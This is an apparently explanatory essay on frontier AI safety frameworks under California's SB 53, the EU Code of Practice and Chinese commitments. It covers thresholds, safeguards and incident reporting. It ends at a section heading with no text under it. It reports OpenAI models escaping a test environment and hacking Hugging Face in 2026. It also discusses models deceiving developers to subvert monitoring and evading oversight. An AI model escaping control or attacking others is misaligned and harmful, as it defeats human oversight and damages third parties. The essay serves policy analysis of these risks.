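# Frontier AI safety frameworks in California, the EU and China: shared substance or shared paperwork

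## What a safety framework is and where the template came from

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, what level of capability or risk will prompt it to act, and what it will then do. It covers only the developer's most capable models, known as frontier models, and only the gravest harms they might help cause, such as a biological attack. Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily wrote the first frameworks in 2023. Frameworks have since become part of law and policy. A California statute, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to adopting one and giving it to the regulator. In China, industry bodies have issued voluntary commitments and a model framework of the same kind.

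California, the EU and China govern technology very differently, but all three now want what looks like the same document from the same sort of company. Developers in all three places may be running comparable tests, stopping at comparable limits and facing comparable consequences if they don't, or they may only be producing similar paperwork. Telling which is the case requires knowing the parts of a framework, because most of them can appear in the document with very little effect on what a developer does.

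### The parts

A safety framework consists mostly of promises that if a model turns out to have a certain capability, the company will take certain measures. The promises are conditional because AI developers often don't know what a model will be able to do before they build it, so nobody can list its dangers in advance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasted this with carmaking, where companies know roughly what a new car will do before they build it. In a statement that Anthropic published for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, he asked his audience to imagine that each new car might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power such as a rocket boost.

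The frameworks of the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, all cover at least two of three risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, including models that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. The Forum says a risk belongs in a framework when the model adds to the danger posed by search engines and other existing tools, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen too suddenly or be too hard to reverse to remedy afterwards. Bias and misinformation mostly fall outside the frameworks, and developers address them under other policies.

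An example with an invented developer, Orrery, and invented numbers shows how the remaining parts fit together. Orrery's framework says it will run a trial during training and again before release. Volunteers with one year of university biology will try to plan the production of a known pathogen, half with the model's help and half with only a search engine. If the volunteers with the model succeed at least twice as often as the others, the model has crossed the threshold. Orrery will then move the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run it, onto a system that criminal hackers are unlikely to break into. It will not release the model to customers until outside biologists have spent a hundred hours trying and failing to get past its refusals and filters. If the biologists succeed and Orrery cannot repair the filters, it will withhold the model and train nothing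 stronger until it can. A named officer judges whether a model has crossed the threshold and reports to the board, which must approve any change to the rule and publish its reasons.

That example has a domain, a test, a threshold, safeguards that the threshold triggers, a decision rule, a responsible person and a procedure for updates. It also has a second, less obvious threshold. The first, the doubled success rate, marks a capability that could enable extreme harm if the company added no protection. The second, based on the biologists' hundred hours, is whether the remaining risk is low enough for release with the protection in place. The Frontier Model Forum finds both kinds of threshold in most frameworks, usually in that order.

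A developer can weaken each part of its framework without changing the table of contents. Orrery could write "ten times" instead of "twice", let its own staff play the attackers, or promise only to consider a delay. It could also change what it compares the model with. A model may look dangerous compared with a search engine but add almost no risk compared with rival models already on sale. Using rival models as the baseline can let risk rise with each release, but a developer that keeps a fixed baseline may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. The Forum treats the choice as an open question.

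### Rules and results

A framework contains general rules. The developer records the results of applying them to a particular model in a separate document, the model report, which SB 53 calls a "transparency report" and the EU Code calls a "Model Report". Orrery's framework would specify the trial and the factor of two. Its model report would give the two groups' success rates, describe what the biologists managed to do, and state the decision.

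OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) shows the difference between a framework's rules and a model's test results. It includes a sample scorecard for an imaginary model, with the letter X where the test percentages would go. In a later revision, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI divided its findings between a Capabilities Report, on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on how the company designed the protections and checked that they work. OpenAI also said it would keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. Outsiders need the results to see whether the company kept to its framework, and they need thresholds fixed beforehand because otherwise the company is free to call any score acceptable.

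### The first frameworks, 2023

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where Paul Christiano and the ARC Evals team were working on how to test models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2023) credited them in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023, the first framework from a major developer.

Anthropic modeled the structure of its framework on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, covered the models that existed then. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that the model directly caused and that would not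 have happened without it. Before training an ASL-3 model, the company would need security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying one, it would need world-class experts to try, and fail, to get help from the model that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse. It would pause if it became able to build models faster than it could meet these conditions. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

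Under such a scheme, it is hard to notice in time that a model is about to cross a threshold at which the company meant to stop, because models grow in large steps and testing one during training is slow. Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have taken to train if methods had not improved. It also aimed to make the tests trigger early, at about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the capability it feared. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then grow at most fourfold before the next, and would still be below the level it feared. This reasoning holds only if the tests draw out everything a model can do, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities.

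A week later ARC Evals, which took the name METR and became an independent nonprofit that December, published a primer titled *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). According to the primer, a good policy covers limits (which observations would make further scaling unsafe), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR argued for such policies partly on political grounds. People who think AI could be extremely dangerous and people who think the worry is premature can both accept a rule that halts development if tests find dangerous capabilities and lets it continue if they don't. But such a rule depends on reliable tests, and METR described the science behind them as very new.

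METR also recognised that careful developers might slow down while careless ones pressed ahead. It suggested an exception under which a company might, in some scenarios, keep scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had tried everything else. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the state that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy already contained a narrower exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards imminent catastrophe.

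METR hoped these policies would serve as practice for regulation and was explicit that it did not intend them as a substitute. Developers would try out tests and limits, outsiders would criticise them, and lawmakers could later draw on the experience, though METR expected outsiders to want higher standards than companies had set for themselves. That expectation is a fair standard for judging the laws and codes that followed, and a statute that only made companies write down what they already did would not meet it.

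Governments took an interest almost at once. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reports that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published safety policies for the summit Britain hosted in November 2023. These policies outlined current practice across many areas, and most were not yet frameworks in the sense used here.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with its Preparedness Framework, in which it acknowledged the earlier scaling policies and linked to the ARC Evals primer. The framework used the same template with different details. OpenAI tracked four domains (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; model autonomy) and graded each one low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. For example, a model would rate "high" for CBRN threats if it gave meaningfully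 better help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI would deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those rated high or below. It promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's.

The two companies also divided authority differently. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company had to consult before the board could approve changes to the policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate made the decisions and could do so without the group's participation. The board could reverse those decisions. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its test results, as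 often as the advisory group decided.

Despite these differences, each company chose its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could rewrite its framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, with a third edition in February 2026 and several amendments after it, so the 2023 terms no longer describe what Anthropic promises.

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

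Google DeepMind had become the third company with a detailed safety policy by the time of the AI Seoul Summit (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2024). At the summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to produce such policies. The sixteen included the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, G42 of Abu Dhabi, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea.

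What they signed, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, follows the company template closely. In the archive copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories undertake to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples;
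- state in advance how they will keep risks within the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds;
- assign roles, responsibilities and resources for all this inside the company;
- publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025.

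The promise not to develop or deploy is the strongest part of the Seoul text, but its force depends entirely on where each company sets its threshold. The sixteen companies agreed on no particular threshold. Each could define its own by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the deployment setting, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The only constraint was that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached the threshold. Signatories could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they were still to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models and their compliance. The companies therefore had to cover the same topics, but each decided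 how much to commit to on each one. The text contains no penalty for a broken promise and makes no one responsible for detecting it.

Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others before the summit, so their absence did not necessarily mean they were indifferent. Two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed all three Chinese signatories among the companies without a published framework.

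Within sixteen months of Seoul, the template had spread to three instruments with quite different legal force. In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued its safety commitments, a voluntary pledge whose wording Singer believes the Seoul text directly inspired. The EU's code of practice followed on 10 July 2025. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up to Code*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, explains that companies sign the code by choice and can then use it to show compliance with the AI Act, a binding regulation. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the only one of the three that itself binds developers who have not signed up to it.

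## California's duty to publish a framework and follow it

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its central provision, section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish on its website a framework for its frontier models (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The section leaves most of the framework's content to the company, but a large developer that ignores its framework now breaks state law rather than only a voluntary promise.

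### Who must write a framework

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses computing power and revenue to define who is covered. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If Orrery, the invented developer from the earlier example, uses 8 × 10^25 operations for its first training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold even though neither stage does so alone.

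A large frontier developer is one that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer below that revenue threshold doesn't need a framework, but it must still publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents to the state and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The threshold spares small firms, but a well-funded laboratory could train a dangerous model before reaching it. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

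"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
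- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under California's definition, a catastrophic risk must involve both a certain scale of harm and a certain type of conduct. A model that escapes its developer's control does not pose a catastrophic risk unless harm on that scale is foreseeable. Still, California's threshold for harm is far lower than the one Anthropic set for "catastrophe" in 2023.

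The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Another exclusion covers the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This bears on the dispute over whether to compare a model with search engines or with rival models. Orrery can rely on the exclusion if a textbook contains the same recipe, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

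### The ten matters

The framework must describe how the developer approaches each of the following:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
2. defining thresholds, in several tiers if it likes, for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
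4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well the mitigations work;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to owe the public a new report;
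7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

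The required framework recognisably follows the companies' own template. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings, which describe frameworks as an existing industry best practice. The attention to internal use matters because a developer can use a powerful model for its own research before any customer has access to it.

The law names these topics but sets no threshold, test or safeguard for any of them. The operative words, "describes how the large frontier developer approaches", apply even to topics that sound like obligations. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but the section does not require it to hire any. The section also does not require a developer to withhold a model whose risks it cannot control. On that point the statute requires less than companies promised in the voluntary Seoul commitments.

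### Holding a developer to its own text

Orrery could set its threshold at twice the success rate of volunteers without the model, or ten times, and satisfy the list either way. The law begins to affect Orrery's conduct once it has chosen. Suppose Orrery promises in its framework that outside biologists will spend a hundred hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, then releases the model after sixty. It has failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

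If Orrery had promised only "appropriate external testing", the attorney general would have to argue about whether sixty hours was appropriate. A developer that writes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the design, because the developers with the most to lose from a strict reading also choose the wording. The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the section doesn't specify how exact a framework has to be. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California faces as it starts to implement the law.

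The act reinforces the duty to follow a published framework by banning materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what frontier developers say about the catastrophic risk from their models and their management of that risk. For large frontier developers, it also covers statements about whether they are implementing and following their frameworks. The act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone would not excuse a claim that nobody had checked.

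The exception is also limited to statements. If Orrery's staff miscounted and honestly reported a hundred hours, the company might escape liability for the report, but it would still have fallen short of its framework. The law's text provides no good-faith defence for that failure, although the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

A developer can also escape a promise by rewriting it. It must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No state body has to approve the change or accept the justification. On its face, the text would let Orrery raise its threshold from twice to ten times just before releasing a model that the old rule would have held back, and publish its justification up to 30 days later. The public would at least learn of the change and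 could compare the two versions. The companies' own promises to publish updates gave no legal guarantee of this.

Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The section doesn't require them to give that information to anyone during that time. The retention rule preserves evidence for a later investigation but doesn't let readers see redacted details, such as a threshold, when the document is published.

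### Reports on models, internal use and incidents

SB 53's version of the model report is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses.

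Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part and any other steps they took under the framework. They can put these in a system card, the technical document that developers often already publish with a model. A company with thorough system cards may have little new to write, though the ban on false statements now applies to their contents. Because the law requires only summaries, a report can give a conclusion without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

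A model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, because the report is tied to deployment. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. For internal use, a large frontier developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. They are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't compare them with the published framework.

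All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
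- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone has been harmed. This mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and California later sued the company, alleging public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

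### What legislators took out

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 as a smaller successor to his SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the official summary in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down and submit to third-party audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident and faced penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that critics objected to its new liability for harms and its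 rule that cloud companies identify their customers.

Newsom accepted that the problem was urgent but wanted rules based on empirical evidence that could change with the technology. He convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". In July Wiener announced, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he would use the group's recommendations to turn SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest developers. The Senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to none in May, before this change, so that vote is poor evidence of unanimous support for the framework duty. The Assembly passed the final version by 45 to 7 in September.

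Legislators loosened the framework duty as they amended the bill. An earlier version in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" describing "in specific detail" the procedures they used to test for catastrophic risk. Legislators replaced this with the duty to describe how the company "approaches" the ten matters. They also deleted a requirement that large developers, from 2030, hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they had substantially complied with their own protocols, and they removed the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions.

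A California Assembly committee analysis lists further changes late in the process. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, limited some incident categories to those that result in actual harm, and made assessments of internal use confidential instead of public. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices a breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. Winshell (2025) criticised the narrowing of SB 53's protections in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

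The loss of the detailed protocol and the audits probably matters more for whether frameworks become comparable than the lower penalty, which attracted attention. Detailed descriptions of tests would have let readers compare companies' procedures, and an auditor could have reported whether each company carried them out.

### What supporters and critics made of it

Supporters presented the law's modest requirements as an advantage. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", and argued that the gap was the lack of any obligation to inform the public. Anthropic, which had published a framework since 2023, also backed the bill. It had little new to write, and the law would put the same duty on competitors that had been less forthcoming.

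Accepting this argument means accepting much of the case that the law only makes existing documents mandatory. METR had expected outsiders to want higher standards than companies set for themselves, but SB 53 sets no higher safety standard. It adds a legal duty to follow the document, which voluntary frameworks lacked, and a legal duty to tell the truth about doing so.

Supporters also see the law as a way to learn. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed, and they think SB 53 can ease this dilemma by generating evidence for later laws. Brookings, in a favourable assessment, describes the framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. This is plausible for the reporting duties. But Brookings also says the catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate,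 and the act's text doesn't support that. The definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks a developer must write about, but nothing in the act makes it a violation to expose the public to such a risk while following a weak framework. The legislature mentions "due care" only in its findings, where it says that collective safety will partly depend on developers taking it.

Trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that the protocols required impractically detailed plans for speculative harms, and that transparency reports could reveal business secrets or weaknesses that attackers might exploit. Some of its objections applied to an earlier draft, such as its criticism of a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which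 the enacted law doesn't contain. The complaint about excessive detail is also weaker against the final wording, which now lets developers decide how much detail to give.

Other critics thought the law did too little. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored it against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. That score depends on the choice of principles, and a disclosure law was unlikely to do well on all of them. The removal of the audits is a more direct problem, because the law's supporters describe it as "trust but verify". Without audits, verification depends on the attorney general, whistleblowers,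 the Office of Emergency Services and readers of the published documents.

After the Hugging Face attack in 2026, Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the original bill, while a spokesperson for the governor told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. OpenAI was therefore asking the law to prescribe a safeguard, which SB 53 had avoided doing.

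### Copies, amendments and federal pre-emption

The legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI published its request, and SB 53 appears to have remained unamended, though Newsom signed two separate laws on AI auditors in September. Other states have followed SB 53's example, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The version of New York's RAISE Act that was awaiting the governor's signature when SB 53 became law was stricter, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah legislator plans to reintroduce a bill on published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers that he withdrew earlier in 2026.

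SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but by the end of November 2026 Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the order among several federal moves that lacked the force of a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply above the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only state laws less stringent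 than the federal one. Under her version, California's framework duty would survive if it were at least as stringent as whatever Congress enacts. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

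## The EU duty to adopt a framework and give it to the regulator

In the European Union, the duty to adopt a safety framework comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, which supplements the binding AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk on the EU market to manage the model's risks, but it doesn't mention a framework. The Code, which the OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) calls a "co-regulatory instrument", turns the Act's general duties into specific measures. Signatories that provide models with systemic risk give their frameworks to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

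### A binding article and a voluntary code

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial tests, which are organised attempts to find a model's weaknesses and ways to misuse it. They must also assess and reduce the risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, lists these duties and adds that an open licence does not automatically exempt a developer from them.

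The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. In their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggested that the Commission could update the threshold or give providers a fast way to contest the presumption for a particular model.

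The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers of models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

Lawyers disagree about what a company gains by signing the Code. *AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm UGGC Avocats, says signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance, while Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* says following the Code alone does not guarantee compliance. Mondaq's reading fits the Act better. Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity to providers that meet European harmonised standards, and until those standards exist, it lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance.

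The two layers also affect what happens when a company breaks its own rules. If Orrery, the invented developer, signs the Code and then skips a test it promised in its framework, it breaks a commitment under the Code, but it breaks the Act only if its remaining testing and safeguards no longer satisfy Article 55. The broken promise would be evidence against Orrery, but the Commission would still have to connect it to a duty in the Act.

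### Who has signed

The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, when the AI Office set up a taskforce for them, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta had publicly refused to sign in July 2025 and had still not done so.

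These accounts name no major Chinese developer as a signatory. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which describes the position around January 2026, lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories. Article 55 still applies to them if they provide a model with systemic risk in the EU, and the Commission included Chinese firms when it sent information requests in August 2026.

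Not every company that signed the Code has to give the AI Office a framework. Notes by AI for Less Suffering quote the Commission's page on the Code, which describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A company whose models all fall below the systemic-risk threshold can sign the whole Code without having to write a framework.

A non-signatory with a model above that line must show the Commission that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means. In principle, it could do so without any document resembling a safety framework. UGGC Avocats noted in 2025 that the Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that choose this route. Signing therefore gives a company a more predictable way to prove compliance, and it may not be a large change for companies that already have their own frameworks. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns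 safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety work aligned with the Code.

### What the Framework must contain

Measure 1.1 of the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework that gives a high-level description of how the signatory assesses and reduces systemic risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers generally accept, so a signatory cannot meet the standard merely by copying most of its competitors. But the Code gives no example of a Framework that meets this standard, so the AI Office and a signatory could disagree about what counts as the forefront.

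The Framework must include:

- the trigger points at which the signatory will run lighter tests during a model's life, and its reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria by which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers, with a justification;
- a high-level description of the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- estimates of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached;
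- whether and how outside parties, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed with a model;
- how it divides responsibility for managing systemic risk;
- how it will update the Framework and approve the new version.

The estimates are forecasts of the company's own progress. Suppose Orrery has three tiers for biological risk and its best model has reached the lowest. Orrery must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds that tier, and might put the chance at 30% within one year and 70% within two. It has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts it makes with other companies. The forecast gives the company and the regulator time to prepare safeguards before a model needs them. Anthropic's frequent tests in 2023 were meant to detect when a model had reached that point.

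A signatory can still write a forecast that is hard to use, because the Code allows time ranges of any width. Its recitals also treat information about future developments as subject to change, and Orrery would not break the Code if its forecast proved wrong. Signatories must explain their reasoning, so the AI Office could at least ask why two similar companies expect the same capability years apart.

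Under Commitment 8 of the Code, signatories must assign responsibility for four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A company is presumed to have met this requirement if, among other things, it gives oversight to a board committee or independent body and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Orrery could not rely on the presumption if its head of research were the only executive monitoring the risks of its models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the assignment of these roles as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification and provides a detailed checklist for it.

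### The four-step risk process

Measure 1.2 commits signatories to carrying out their frameworks. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and start again from the first step. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

Between these full assessments, the signatory runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points defined in its Framework. It might base these points on time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. If the results are worrying, it should test more broadly or repeat the full process. It must also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents.

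Every signatory with a model under the chapter has to assess four specified risks:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, including cases where a model makes them significantly easier to cause or more harmful;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
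- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The Frontier Model Forum identified three domains common to its members' frameworks, and harmful manipulation is not one of them. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but a signatory that had never assessed manipulation would have to add tests and tiers for it, which would change the content of its framework and not only the labels.

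Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, privacy violations, concentration of power and harm to animals. A risk found this way counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company might therefore leave discrimination out of the later steps if it decides that less capable models cause it just as readily, but it could not exclude a specified risk on those grounds.

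To analyse a risk, signatories gather outside information, test the model, map out how harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity. The tests must be at least state-of-the-art and include open-ended exploration to find behaviour that testers did not anticipate. The rules for the final estimate are looser. The Code would let Orrery report a 2% yearly chance of an attack causing a billion euros of damage and a competitor report a "moderate" risk, although a reader could not then tell which company thought its model was more dangerous.

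### Updates, yearly assessments and the regulator's copy

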